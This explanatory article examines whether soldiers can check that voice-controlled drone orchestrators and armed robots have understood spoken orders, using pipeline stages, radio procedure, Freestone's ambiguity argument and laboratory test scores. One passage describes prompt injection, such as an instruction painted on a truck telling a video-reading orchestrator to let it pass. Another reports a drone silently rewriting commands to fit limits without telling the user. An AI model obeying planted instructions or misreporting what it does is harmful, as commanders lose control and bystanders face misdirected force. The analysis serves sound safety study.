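# Can soldiers check that an autonomous weapon or military robot has understood a spoken order?

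## How a spoken order becomes machine action

Armed forces are developing software that lets a soldier direct drones and ground robots by speaking. The soldier says what should happen, the software works out which vehicle should do what, and the vehicles carry it out. Much of the attraction is that one soldier without special training could direct a whole formation. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) reports that under the older arrangement, each drone needs at least one trained person at the remote control for all but basic tasks. Speech is also quicker than typing, and it leaves the soldier's hands free for a weapon.

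But ordinary speech leaves a good deal unsaid, so the software may derive a task that the speaker did not mean. That is a *misread order*, even if nobody notices. Here, software "understands" an order if the task it derives matches what the speaker meant, whether or not it has a mind. Whether the person in charge can spot a mismatch in time depends on the steps between the spoken order and the vehicle's action, and on which of those steps people can inspect.

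### The main terms

An *orchestrator* is software that turns one person's order into tasks for several unmanned vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's technology office in Silicon Valley, opened a prize competition for one in January 2026. DIU (2026) described the job as translating a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into machine execution. *Commander's intent* is the purpose and desired end state of an order, including limits that may go unsaid because any competent subordinate would know them. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed one of the military groups behind the competition, wanted people to express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language, a list that can also be used to check a spoken order.

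Some orders need little interpretation. The competition's guidance for industry, which Breaking Defense quotes, includes "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", which specifies five numbered craft and a standard diagonal formation. Another sample order tells the vehicles to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The line is named, but the software must determine what counts as a threat.

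The part of an orchestrator that handles such language is usually a *large language model* (LLM), an AI model trained on text that can turn ordinary language into plans, code or structured commands. It produces its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis on robots that follow instructions, gives the standard formula. For a prompt c, the probability of an output of n tokens is

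p(w₁ … wₙ | c) = p(w₁ | c) × p(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | c, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The prompt c can contain the order, a list of available commands and a few worked examples. The same mechanism then produces a formal task as easily as an English sentence. The formula measures how likely a string of tokens is, given the prompt. Quartey points out that a high probability does not prove that the translation kept the user's meaning.

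An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon's directive on such weapons defines them in nearly the same words and includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). In looser terms, a machine with a human *in the loop* waits for approval, while one with a human *on the loop* acts unless a person stops it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches these roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous and operator-supervised categories, and criticizes the interchangeable use of terms for human control. The phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in Pentagon policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old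 Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the directive's 2023 revision. All these categories describe who acts and when, so a weapon in any of them can still misinterpret an order.

### One order, five stages

Suppose a platoon commander has two drones and an armed ground robot, and says, "Watch the farm east of the bridge and stop any truck that leaves."

Of the items on Donovan's list, the order gives two effects and a trigger, but no end time, no priority if two things happen at once, and no limit on force. Whether the robot is now acting as an autonomous weapon also depends on what "stop" means. The robot attacks nothing if "stop" means parking across the road, but if it allows shooting, the robot will choose which trucks fit the description and attack them after the commander has finished speaking.

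Between the voice and the vehicles lie five stages, each with an output that a person could inspect.

| Stage | Output for the farm order | Point of intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | The order as text | The transcript |
| Task extraction | Observe: farm. If a truck leaves: stop it. Force: not stated. End: not stated. | The stated task |
| Grounding | One farm outlined on a map; later, a box around a truck in the video | The marked places and objects |
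| Planning and allocation | Drone 1 circles the farm, drone 2 covers the back track, the robot waits at the gate | The plan |
| Execution | Movement, video, position reports | The action under way |

Not all real systems divide the work this way. A single model could in principle turn microphone and camera input directly into vehicle commands. Krishnan and Ting (2026) argue against this in *Drone-Megaddon 2026* because, when a drone controlled by a single model follows the wrong car, nobody can tell whether the language, the vision or the placement went wrong. Their proposed design keeps the layers separate and requires human confirmation after each. The paper reports no test results, but it describes in unusual detail how speech could control several drones. They note that the architectures of defence platforms are mostly classified. Quartey adds that a learned model may produce motor commands,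 a choice of skills, program code or a formal task, and that the type of output determines which decisions people can examine separately. People can intervene at the points listed in the table only if designers have built those points into the system.

**Speech recognition.** Over engine noise, the software can mistake "stop" for "spot". The result is still a sensible order, and a drone that follows it will film the truck as it drives away. Mistaking "spot" for "stop" is worse. A commander can catch either error in the transcript if she reads the word on the screen instead of relying on her memory of what she said. But even a correct transcript doesn't show which farm the software will choose or how it will interpret "stop", so all the later errors remain possible.

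**Task extraction.** The software now turns the sentence into a structured task. The danger is that it will fill in details the order left out. If the order doesn't say what force to use, for example, the model might enter "disable the vehicle" because an example in its prompt did so for an order that also left force unstated.

Designers can block some bad outputs automatically. In Krishnan and Ting's design, the model may return only commands, a clarifying question, or a refusal with a reason. Constrained decoding limits its output to text that fits the grammar of the command language. The software then checks that each destination is inside the operating area and outside no-fly zones, and that each drone is selected and able to fly. These checks catch impossible commands, but a misread order can pass all of them. For example, the software could accept the wrong farm as a destination if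 that farm is in a permitted area.

A plain statement of the task can be a better check because it can show what the software added to the order. In Krishnan and Ting's worked example, an operator asks four drones to sweep a slope for a lost hiker in an orange jacket and report back if one of them finds him. The panel on the operator's phone then shows that a drone will hover and report on a match. The operator never mentioned hovering, but can object to it because the panel shows that the software added it. Repeating the request would not have revealed the addition. Likewise, in the farm example, a screen showing "stop any truck that leaves" would only repeat the commander's ambiguous wording.

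**Grounding** links words in an order to particular objects, places and times in the world. In Quartey's example, a system that correctly recognises red books may still pick the wrong one when the instruction was about the red book on the table. The orchestrator can make the same mistake, with more serious consequences, if two farms lie east of the bridge. A commander who knows the ground will see the mistake at once from an outline on the map, but one who has seen the farm only from the road may find the outline less useful. The outline also does not show what the vehicles will do there, since it looks the same for watching a farm as for attacking one.

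The commander can check the farm beforehand, but she can check a truck only once it moves, and none has left when she gives the order. For objects in a video feed, Krishnan and Ting propose showing a box on a paused frame, which the operator accepts or rejects. In their hiker scenario, a drone finds a candidate 1 minute 47 seconds after the order, and the operator accepts it 11 seconds later. That delay hardly matters when the target is a man lying still on a slope, but a truck at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 150 metres in that time. A still frame can also show that the object is a truck without showing that it has left the farm, because a truck passing the gate on the public road may look exactly like one that has just come out of it.

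**Planning and allocation.** The planner decides which vehicle goes where. Krishnan and Ting use conventional optimisation for the geometry, not the language model. To search an area, the program divides it into cells and assigns one to each drone. To gather drones around a point, it assigns them positions that minimise total travel. They expect planning to take under half a second for a dozen drones, and a multi-drone command to take two to six seconds in total, including the language model's time.

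These calculations don't account for what the commander left unsaid. The best place to block trucks from the farm may be on the only road to a clinic, which any sergeant would keep open. The planner could still block that road, because the task it was given contained no such limit. Quartey points out that a plan can satisfy a specification even when the specification misrepresents the instruction. Proof that the plan fits the task therefore doesn't rule out an error in the task itself.

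The commander can see from positions on a map that the robot will block the clinic road, or that nobody covers the back track. But the positions don't show conditional behaviour, so a robot symbol at the gate looks the same whether the robot will block the road, sound a warning or open fire.

During execution, the software can have the right task but lose track of its target. If a truck passes behind a barn and another emerges, for example, the tracking software may follow the second truck. In Krishnan and Ting's design, the drone hovers when it loses a target, which at least avoids a guess. Soldiers can check what happens, rather than what the software predicts, only by watching the action. Quartey observes that a command to close a robot's gripper is not sufficient evidence that it holds a book. Likewise, a command to block a road is not evidence that a truck stopped.

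A commander may discover a misunderstood order too late to correct it. Two drones circling the correct farm look identical whether the order was interpreted as "stop" or "spot" until a truck drives out, and by then the commander has only seconds to react. She may also be unable to see what the drones are doing. The competition's guidance lists enemy jamming and broken links as expected conditions, and Breaking Defense quotes its requirement that displays show the real state of communications, "preventing false assumptions of control". The same article describes software that should adapt its plan to new information without freezing and asking the human for new instructions. Each adaptation can involve a new interpretation of the order, made after the commander's last check. If the link is down, a human who is nominally on the loop cannot monitor the system or intervene.

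### Heard, understood, will comply, go ahead

Military radio procedure has long had separate words for hearing a message, understanding it and agreeing to comply, which everyday speech runs together. In *ACP 125(G)*, a manual of radio procedure for allied forces, ROGER means that a station has received the last transmission satisfactorily, and READ BACK asks the other station to repeat the transmission exactly as received. ACKNOWLEDGE goes beyond hearing and asks for confirmation that the message was both received and understood. WILCO means that the station has received the message, understands it and will comply. EXECUTE is the sender's instruction to carry out an order already sent.

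The same four questions apply to a machine: did it hear the words, did it understand them, will it do what it understood, and did someone authorise it? A yes to one does not guarantee a yes to the others. The software can transcribe an order perfectly and still pick the wrong farm, or identify the right task and then do something else. In Krishnan and Ting's design, if the placement calculation takes longer than a second, the system falls back on sending every drone to a single point, with small random offsets, and displays a warning banner. The drones then do not take up the positions the order called for, even though the software read it correctly.

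Even between people, "I understand" is only a self-report, and a soldier can say WILCO in good faith and still drive to the wrong bridge. A spoken "understood" from an orchestrator is weaker evidence still, because software can produce that word whatever the task record contains. The outputs of each stage are better evidence. A soldier can use the transcript to check whether the system heard the order correctly, and the stated task and marked places to check whether it understood. Checking compliance requires the plan and then the behaviour itself. The Pentagon's directive requires interfaces to indicate clearly which actions the system will perform (Scharre, 2023, annotated copy), but a display can meet this requirement by accurately showing actions based on a misread order.

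Authorisation differs in kind from the other three, because it is a fact about a person.

### Why approval does not show understanding

In an *interpretation check*, a person compares the machine's interpretation of an order with what the speaker meant. *Authorisation* is permission to act. One tap on a screen can serve as both, which makes them easy to confuse.

Suppose the screen reads "Stop trucks leaving farm: approve?" and the commander taps yes. She means a roadblock at the northern farm, but the software has interpreted her order as gunfire at the southern farm. The prompt would have been the same if the software had interpreted her correctly, so her tap authorises the action without confirming that the order was understood. An approval step checks interpretation only if the screen shows something that would look different had the machine misread the order, and the person looks at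 it.

Some invented numbers make the point sharper. By Bayes' rule,

P(misread | approved) = P(approved | misread) × P(misread) ÷ P(approved)

Suppose the software misreads 5 orders in 100, and with the bare prompt the commander approves 98% of the correctly read orders and 90% of the misread ones. About 4.6% of the orders she approves are then misread, barely less than the 5% she started with. Suppose the screen also outlines the farm and adds "robot may fire on the vehicle", and she still approves 98% of the correctly read orders but only 20% of the misread ones. The share of misread orders among those she approves then falls to about 1.1%, although she has the same authority and taps the same button.

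In Krishnan and Ting's proposal, the operator inspects a preview, then taps once to both confirm it and authorise the next step. They insist that operators will not dismiss these previews without reading them, but their proposal does not test this. They also let a single drone make simple moves after a one-second grace period unless the operator cancels. That may be reasonable for a short move, but it grants permission without a check, since one second of silence does not show that anyone compared anything.

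A commander may also confirm that the robot has identified the right farm and understood what "stop" means, but not want it to act yet. Radio procedure already allows for this. A sender who begins with EXECUTE TO FOLLOW gives the whole order first, and the receiver waits to hear EXECUTE before acting, which leaves time to ask which farm is meant.

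## Why an order can be read in more than one way

Software can recognize every word of an order and still be unable to identify which farm is meant, because the words may fit two farms equally well. Jamie Freestone, a research associate at the Australian National University who works on the philosophy of autonomous systems, takes this as a reason to keep ordinary language away from any machine whose mistakes could be serious. The Australian Army published his study, *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command* (2026), as its Occasional Paper 41. Its evidence about language models comes from mid-2025 and earlier, so his claims about what models cannot do may be out of date, but this doesn't affect his claims about English.

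Companies are selling the feature he objects to. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* describes software from the startup Scout AI that lets a commander say "find the red vehicle", much as she would to a human soldier.

### Ordinary, military and programming language

Freestone defines communication broadly, as an attempt to control another's behaviour without force. By this definition, a sergeant, a programmer and a hissing cat all give commands. He compares their methods by how complex the commands can be, how ambiguous they are, and how much context the receiver needs.

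| | Complexity | Ambiguity | Context the receiver must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language | High | Always present, in varying amounts | Surroundings, shared culture, earlier conversation |
| Military communication | High | Lower, thanks to training and convention | Less, but still a shared training and background |
| Programming language | High | Minimal | None, because the programmer has to state everything |

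The three differ little in complexity, so the argument rests on ambiguity and context. Freestone traces both to evolution. Bees benefit from reporting pollen accurately to their sisters, while a cat benefits from arching its back to look bigger to a rival. People talk to friends and rivals, and their language suits both honesty and deceit. This matters little for the farm order, because the platoon commander has no wish to deceive her own robot. Freestone also mentions economy, which explains more. Speakers reuse a small stock of common words and leave listeners to work out the rest from the situation, and a commander in a hurry has good reason to do this.

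A program for the same job would need more detail. It might read: from 14:00 to 18:00, for each vehicle of type TRUCK that crosses line G outward, unless it is also of type AMBULANCE, block the road at point P with weapons locked. In each clause, the programmer had to decide in advance something that the spoken order left open.

Even so, the program doesn't remove all the uncertainty. TRUCK has one meaning inside the program, but the machine still has to classify what its camera records, such as a tractor pulling a trailer, as a truck or something else. For machines that act outdoors, programmed and spoken orders therefore differ less in ambiguity than the table suggests.

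### What the farm order leaves open

The order was "Watch the farm east of the bridge and stop any truck that leaves." Freestone borrows a list of five differences between natural and formal languages from the psychologist Steven Pinker's book *The Language Instinct*. Most of them appear in this order or in what the commander might say next.

The most obvious reason is that a word can have several meanings. An order to "stop" a vehicle could mean parking across the road, signalling the driver to halt, or shooting out the engine. All three are normal uses of the word, so a dictionary can't show which one the speaker meant.

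"The farm" has only one relevant meaning but may refer to either of two places. A commander who says it assumes that her listener can tell which farm she means, perhaps because the platoon discussed it an hour ago. Words such as "here", "now" and "that" cause a related problem, which Pinker calls *deixis*, because what they refer to depends on the situation in which someone says them. If the commander points and says "block that road", the microphone doesn't pick up the gesture.

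The phrase "any truck" lacks what Pinker calls logical explicitness, because listeners have to supply part of the meaning themselves. In his example, people who are told that Ralph is an elephant and that elephants have tusks assume that Ralph has his own tusks and doesn't share a set with the herd, although nobody has said so. People adjust the meaning of "any truck" in the same way. Read literally, the order covers an ambulance built on a truck chassis, but most soldiers would let it through, or at least ask. The literal reading is probably wrong here, so a machine can't avoid misreading the order just by sticking to the words.

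The order also has no stated end. It might lapse after the first truck, at dusk, or only when the commander cancels it. The word "any" suggests that the order covers more than one truck, but doesn't indicate whether it lapses at dusk.

Later orders can also be ambiguous because of *co-reference*, where different expressions refer to the same thing. Suppose two trucks have left and the commander says, "If it turns back, let it go." She means the truck she is watching on her screen, but the software may attach "it" to the other. Synonyms also cause trouble, because she may use "stop", "halt" and "hold up" interchangeably while a model derives a different task from each.

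If "stop" has three possible meanings, there are two farms, the order may or may not cover ambulances, and it could end in three ways, then the same thirteen words fit 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 different tasks. A machine with no other information, limited to yes-or-no questions, might need six of them to find the right task. Anyone who knew the situation would dismiss most of the 36, and much of the disagreement with Freestone is about how far that knowledge can narrow the choice.

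### Intent that is not in the words

An order doesn't state everything the commander wants. Freestone quotes a study by Maarten Schadd and colleagues on how machines might understand command intent, which gives avoiding casualties as an example of an intent that usually goes unstated. People who share an education and outlook can leave more unsaid, while people with different educations or cultures can infer different intents from the same order. Freestone concludes that neither a human nor a machine can extract these unstated intents from the command alone.

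Two commanders can give the same order and want different things. Suppose both speak the farm order, word for word. One would let ambulances through, but the other would not, having heard that enemy fighters are driving a stolen one. An interpreter that has only the words must read both orders the same way, so it will misread one of them. A more intelligent interpreter would make the same mistake, because the order doesn't mention the stolen ambulance.

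But the proof depends on the word "alone". A sergeant who attended the morning briefing knows about the stolen ambulance, and the text of the briefing might give a machine the same information. Similarly, nothing in the order protects the clinic road from the earlier example, but a map that marks the clinic would protect it if combined with a standing rule to keep medical routes open.

The case is harder if the commander hasn't thought about ambulances. She then has no intention about them for anyone to infer, however much context they have. Somebody has to ask her, and her answer will be a new decision.

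Armies can't assume that their own people share intent reliably either. In *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, Shattuck examined how commanders passed on their intent in four US Army combat battalions and described the findings as sobering.

### The charge of the Light Brigade

In the best-known misread order in British military history, a cavalry commander took "the guns" to mean the wrong guns. At Balaclava in October 1854, during the Crimean War, Lord Raglan saw from high ground that Russian troops were preparing to haul away guns they had captured on a nearby ridge. He sent the cavalry a written order to advance rapidly to the front and stop the enemy from carrying away the guns. Lord Lucan, who commanded the cavalry, was in the valley and could not see the guns on the ridge. The guns he could see belonged to a Russian battery at the far end of the valley. The Light Brigade,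 more than 600 horsemen, charged that battery under fire from the front and both sides, and over a hundred died.

Freestone mentions the charge only briefly, as a vague order that led to disaster, but some of the details support his argument and others count against it. "The guns" meant one set of weapons to someone on the hill and another to someone in the valley. Lucan could therefore have repeated the message perfectly and still sent his men the wrong way, which supports Freestone's view of the medium.

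The information that would have prevented the charge did exist, however. Raglan had earlier ordered the cavalry to take any chance to recover the heights, and he meant the new order as a continuation of that one. Read together, the two orders point to the ridge. Lucan also asked Captain Nolan, the officer who had brought the message, which guns Raglan meant. Nolan answered by waving his arm, toward the valley according to most accounts. The failure was therefore due partly to the order's wording and partly to Lucan's question never reaching Raglan, the only man who knew the answer. An orchestrator with a working radio link can at least ask the commander directly.

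Freestone's other historical case is Gettysburg, in the American Civil War, where General Robert E. Lee told a subordinate to take a hill "if practicable". The subordinate decided that it wasn't, and Union troops kept the hill. Lee had made clear which hill he meant, but not what counted as practicable. A robot told to stop trucks "if it's safe" would likewise have to set its own threshold for safety.

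### How armies narrow the language

Armies have responded with fixed order formats, which make the commander cover the same headings every time. Freestone gives the example of SMEAC, which NATO and US forces use. Its headings are situation, mission, execution, administration and logistics, and command and signal. The platoon commander could mention the clinic under "situation". The format reminds her to say something there, but what she says can still be vague.

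Brevity codes go further by attaching one agreed meaning to a word or short phrase. NATO air defence, for example, has three settings for permission to fire. WEAPONS FREE allows fire at any target not identified as friendly, WEAPONS TIGHT only at targets identified as hostile, and WEAPONS HOLD only in self-defence or on a formal order. The commander could rule out most of the dangerous readings of "stop" by adding WEAPONS HOLD to the farm order. Her software would still need to define self-defence for a robot when a truck is coming towards it.

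Read-back guards only against mishearing and leaves the wording as ambiguous as it was.

All these devices assume a trained human at the other end. *Battle management languages* are formal languages for orders and reports, intended to let software process an order without such a person and without interpreting prose. Coalitions also wanted them because partner armies differ in language and military culture. *Conceptual Requirements for Command and Control Languages* (Tolk, Diallo and colleagues, 2009) defines the coalition version as "the unambiguous language used to command and control forces and equipment". Early versions of these languages organised an order by who, what, when, where and why, and later work added a full grammar. The paper also discusses constraints of space, time and operations. In such a language, the farm would be a set of coordinates and the end time would have its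 own place in the order.

The drawback is that nobody talks like this. Freestone observes that no language yet works both for people talking to each other and for people commanding machines. An orchestrator seems to offer a way round the problem, because the commander can speak English and leave the model to write the formal order. *Are Large Language Models Safe for Military Use?*, a shorter article by Freestone from the Australian Army Research Centre, describes it as ironic that armies, after working hard to constrain their language, would now let in the least constrained software anyone has built.

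The model then has to settle every ambiguity that the formal language doesn't allow, including how much force "stop" permits. Freestone worries that the commander's intent gets lost at this point, and it may be. But the formal order also records the model's choice in terms with a fixed meaning, so the commander can check it like any other stated task if she knows the notation or sees it translated into plain words.

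### Will better models help?

Freestone makes what he calls a big claim: "While the models will improve, the medium (NL) will not", where NL means natural language. The part about the medium is easy to accept, since "stop" will still have several meanings in English in 2036. He then argues that nobody will ever be able to command machines reliably through natural language if it is too ambiguous and too dependent on context to work as a command language, a premise that needs much more support.

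Some notation helps to show how much follows. Let w be the words of an order, c the context available to the interpreter, and t a task the speaker might have meant. An interpreter that has to choose at once does best by choosing the most probable task, and its chance of error is then

lowest possible error = 1 − max P(t | w, c)

where the maximum is over all the tasks t. Suppose that commanders who speak the farm order in a given situation mean a roadblock nine times in ten and gunfire the tenth. Even a perfect interpreter will choose the roadblock and be wrong one time in ten. A better model can approach this floor but can't get below it. Freestone is right to that extent.

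But the height of the floor depends on c as well as w. If the machine learns that the platoon's orders forbid firing on vehicles, or asks "May the robot shoot?" and gets an answer, the remaining doubt about "stop" can fall almost to zero even though the English sentence hasn't changed. This is the strongest reply to Freestone. People have always given each other ambiguous orders, and they mostly manage because they know the situation and can ask questions. If the machine can do both, ambiguous words need not make the task ambiguous.

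Freestone's own evidence gives the reply some support. To explain why earlier attempts to program computers in English failed, he quotes a 2001 paper by John Pane and Brad Myers, who wrote that a computer "cannot infer from context or enter into a clarification dialog". Language models can now do both to some degree, and Freestone cites a system that asks clarifying questions before it writes code. He also accepts that a model trained on military jargon and doctrine would be more likely to interpret orders correctly. If changing the receiver reduces errors while the language stays the same, the language can't be the only limit on how well orders are understood.

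Still, context has to be a very reliable guide when an order leaves several points open. Suppose it lets the machine settle each of the four open points in the farm order correctly 95% of the time, and that the errors are independent. The machine would then get all four right only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴), so it would misread nearly one order in five.

Clarifying questions have limits too. A machine will produce one only if it detects an ambiguity, so a model that assigns high confidence to the southern farm will not check which farm was meant. Questions also take time, as Freestone points out, and the one about the ambulance may not occur to anyone until an ambulance is at the gate.

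Freestone has two further answers to the comparison with people. First, human soldiers belong to a network of obligation and punishment, whereas a machine can't face a court martial. This difference matters a good deal for responsibility, but less for interpretation. Fear of a court martial may give a sergeant a reason to ask before he shoots, but it doesn't tell him which farm his commander meant, and designers can require a machine to ask without any threat of punishment. Second, Freestone argues that matching the error rate of human communication would not be good enough for high-stakes tasks. That is a judgement about acceptable risk, and it could be correct even if machines interpreted orders as well as sergeants do.

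Freestone also has an argument that doesn't depend on ambiguity. Conventional software rejects commands that break its grammar, whereas a language model responds to any text and takes in instructions and data through the same channel. Attackers can therefore hide instructions in material that the model will read, which security researchers call *prompt injection*. If the orchestrator reads writing in its video feed, someone could paint a truck with an instruction to let it pass. The machine would then derive a task the commander didn't mean, even if her order was perfectly clear. More context makes this problem worse, because every added source is another place to hide an instruction. Some of the experts Freestone cites think the weakness is permanent, though he says this remains to be seen.

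The same words can carry different intents, so no interpreter can always be right from words alone. Logic settles little else in this dispute, and most of the rest has to be measured. Researchers can give models and human subordinates the same incomplete orders, maps and briefings, and count how often each identifies the task the speaker meant. They can also test whether commanders learn to give fuller orders after a machine has questioned them a few times, as Freestone expects, and measure how much of the necessary context reaches a machine in the field. For the farm order, the most important measurement is whether a model can recognize when it needs to ask for clarification. Since a model would be useless under fire if it queried every order, and would be guessing if it never asked, a fair test has to count both needless and missing questions.

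## Laboratory tests of whether machines understand commands

A robot can score well on one measure of understanding and badly on another in the same experiment. *The Conversation is the Command* (Nwankwo and Rueckert, 2024) reports that an office robot recognised 99.13% of commands but identified only 55.20% of objects correctly. Neither figure measures how often the robot did what the person meant. Such scores can still help locate errors if it is clear whether the test measured hearing the words, working out the task or finding the right object.

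### One wrong word

Engineers usually measure speech recognition by its *word error rate*. They compare the transcript with what the speaker said and count the substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I). If the speaker said N words, then

word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

Suppose the platoon commander tells her armed robot, "You are not cleared to fire," and the transcript reads "You are now cleared to fire." One word in six is wrong, so the error rate is about 17%. The rate would be the same if the software had written "clear" for "cleared", which wouldn't change the meaning of the order. Because the measure gives every word the same weight, a low average doesn't show whether the errors were harmless or changed what the orders meant.

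Speech recognisers can make this kind of mistake because they don't go by sound alone. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Real-Time UAV Control* (2025), which describes a small drone that takes spoken orders in English and Arabic, gives the standard rule. For a recording X, the recogniser chooses the words W that maximise

P(X | W) × P(W)

The first term measures how well the words fit the sound, and the second how probable those words are in the language. The second term corrects many garbled words, but it helps little here because "not cleared" and "now cleared" are both normal English. If engine noise covers the end of the word, the software may choose the more common phrase. The drone's English recogniser also uses a *bigram* model, which estimates each word's probability from only the word before it, so it can't take into account that the commander banned all firing a minute earlier.

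The paper reports an average recognition accuracy of 95%, but not how many people spoke or how many commands they gave. It mentions indoor, outdoor and noisy conditions but gives no separate score for each. It also doesn't make clear whether the 95% refers to words or to whole commands. If it refers to whole commands, the software gets one order in twenty wrong. If it refers to words, and errors are independent, the software would recognize all thirteen words of the farm order correctly only about 51% of the time (0.95¹³). The paper's accuracy claim is also for utterances shorter than two seconds, and the farm order takes longer than that to say.

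Telkes, Angleraud and Pieters (2023), in *Instructing Hierarchical Tasks to Robots by Verbal Commands*, had one non-native English speaker give a robot arm 16 commands ten times each. The software recognised all 160 attempts in quiet and 149 of 160 in noise like that of a busy restaurant. Five of the commands accounted for all 11 failures. In the noise, the software recognised "open tool" and "close tool", which work the gripper, seven times out of ten each, but it recognised "stop robot" and "stop execution" every time.

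It is reassuring that the software recognised the stop commands despite the noise, but ten successes are weak evidence. Software that missed a quarter of commands would still get all ten right in about one test in eighteen. Results for one speaker also can't show how much accents matter. The researchers had tuned the recogniser by removing words unsuited to robot instructions and adding ones they expected, which helps with a fixed list of commands but would help less with a commander who speaks freely.

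The published counts also don't separate commands the software missed from commands it mistook for others. A soldier who sees that nothing has happened can repeat the order. But if the software mistakes "open" for "close", the gripper does the opposite of what she wanted.

Neither experiment reports results for frightened or exhausted speakers, or for speech over a military radio. The drone's software does discard sound outside 300 to 3,400 hertz, roughly the range of a traditional telephone call, so its 95% result reflects one limitation of many voice radios. But radios also cut words off and drop parts of sentences, and filtering a clean recording doesn't reproduce that.

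### From the right words to the wrong task

Once the drone's software has a transcript, an LLM extracts the action, direction and distance, and a second pass turns these into Python code. The researchers compared models from three families in September and October 2025. They report unsafe code in 3% of cases for GPT, 8% for Gemini and 15% for DeepSeek. Newer models have since replaced these, so the ranking may no longer hold.

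The paper counts code as unsafe if it breaks fixed limits on height, speed and battery charge, so these rates don't measure misunderstanding. Three experts also marked the code on six criteria, including structure, error handling and documentation. Movement precision, worth 15% of the marks, came closest to measuring understanding, but no criterion covered whether the program did what the speaker meant. A drone that flew left after an order to fly right could stay within every limit, and its code could still earn good marks.

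The paper's own examples show how hard it is to say what counts as correct. In one, the software turns an Arabic command, which the paper translates as "Ascend two meters forward", into two movements, two metres up and two metres forward, although the speaker gave only one distance. She might have wanted a two-metre climb and a small move forward, or a two-metre path at a slant. The paper presents the result as a normal case of extraction, and it may well be what she wanted, but the command is too ambiguous to tell from the wording alone.

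The software also fills gaps in commands with default values, so "go higher" becomes a climb of half a metre. Default values are sensible for flying a toy-sized drone indoors, but not for deciding how much force the farm order allows.

If a command breaks the drone's limits, the software either gives a spoken warning or rewrites the command into a permitted one. According to the paper, a user who changes "one meter" to "three meters" will get a higher climb. But the safety limits cap the height at 2.5 metres, so a drone that obeyed the cap would have to stop short or refuse. Rewriting the order keeps the drone away from the ceiling, but without a warning the user has no sign that the drone is carrying out a different order from the one she gave.

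In the published examples, the only input the software rejects is a greeting, "Hello how are you today", with variants in Arabic and in a mixture of Arabic and English. Rejecting small talk is useful because soldiers near a microphone will talk to each other. But it is much easier than catching a sensible-sounding order that the machine shouldn't carry out as it stands, such as "follow the truck" when the camera shows two trucks, or "land on the roof" when there is no roof. The test used four kinds of input: valid commands, irrelevant speech, commands in Arabic and commands that mix languages. None was designed to test ambiguity or negation.

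An ordinary test score can hide a failure to understand negation. If 5 of 100 test commands contain "not", software that ignores the word but gets everything else right scores 95%. A better test would pair each negated order with its positive version, such as "do not block the clinic road" with "block the clinic road", so that the same software would score only 50%.

The test also has to score the whole route, since a prohibition can apply to everything the robot does on the way. Quartey uses the example of a household robot, where reaching a sofa while avoiding part of the room is a different requirement from just reaching the sofa. If the commander says "go to the gate, but don't use the clinic road", a test that checks only whether the robot reached the gate will pass a robot that took the clinic road.

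### Two scores from 2024

Nwankwo and Rueckert's 99.13% is hard to compare with the 84.37% that Srivastava and Dames (2024) report for a delivery robot in *Speech-Guided Sequential Planning for Autonomous Navigation using Large Language Model Meta AI*, because the two experiments differed in almost every respect that could affect the score.

| | Nwankwo and Rueckert | Srivastava and Dames |
|---|---|---|
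| People | 21, mostly students | 10 volunteers |
| Form of command | Typed into a chat window | Spoken |
| Commands | Go to a place, identify an object or report status; total not stated | Fetch an item and deliver it; ten per person, five supplied and five of their own |
| Setting | Simulation, and a four-legged robot in an 11-room office and a corridor | University building; the command test was separate from the robot runs |
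| Language model | Mostly GPT-2 | Llama 3, 8-billion-parameter version |
| Counted as correct | The software's label matched the true label | The volunteer reported that the software had classified the command correctly |
| Score | 99.13% | 84.37% |

The 99.13% figure does not include speech recognition errors because the test involved no speech. The task was also fairly easy, because the software matched the language model's output against a list of predefined actions and information requests. Each named destination, such as the secretary's office, had its own stored coordinates. The result shows that people could phrase a request in their own words and still get the right item from the list. It is much weaker evidence that a robot would correctly interpret an order that could refer to either of two farms.

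The number of commands may have been small too. One error in 115 commands would give 99.13%, and one failure in 49 trips would give the 97.96% that the paper reports for navigation. Larger totals could produce the same percentages, but without the totals a reader can't tell how much luck affected the results.

Srivastava and Dames tested more of the chain. Google's speech recognition produced the transcript, then Llama 3 extracted the item, the pickup point and the destination. A mistake in either step could make the result wrong, and the published average doesn't separate the two kinds of error. The ten volunteers judged the results themselves. This has the advantage that each speaker knew what she meant, but the volunteers may not have applied the same standard.

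There is also something odd about the figure. Ten people giving ten commands each makes 100 trials, and if every trial counted equally, the average would have to be a whole number. Srivastava and Dames don't explain how they arrived at 84.37%. (Getting 81 right out of 96 would come very close, so they may have left out four trials, but that is a guess.)

The volunteers' account of the errors is more useful than the average. They said that putting "the" or "a" before a place or an item confused the system. Most people would consider these the least important words in an order, but here they could cause errors in the stage after transcription, even when the transcript was correct. The farm order contains "the" twice, each time before a place.

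The researchers also found that larger versions of Llama 3 tended to invent details. When asked to go to the "TRAIL lab", a larger model might add a made-up room number such as "Room 111". They chose the smaller model partly for this reason. A made-up number is dangerous because it can look more precise than the original request, and the building may really have a Room 111. Their robot also couldn't tell a user that it hadn't understood, and they left adding that ability for future work.

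GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is far weaker than Llama 3, but it scored higher because its test was easier, so the comparison doesn't show which language model was better. To choose between two orchestrators, an army would likewise have to give both the same orders, in the same noise, with the same rule for what counts as correct, rather than compare the accuracy figures in their brochures.

### Finding the right object

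The weakest result in either study is the 55.20% for identifying objects. Nwankwo and Rueckert used CLIP, a model that combines vision and language by measuring how well a written label fits an image. Their software turns the image and each label on a list into a string of numbers, f(image) and f(label), and multiplies them to get a similarity score. It then chooses

recognised object = the label with the highest f(image) · f(label)

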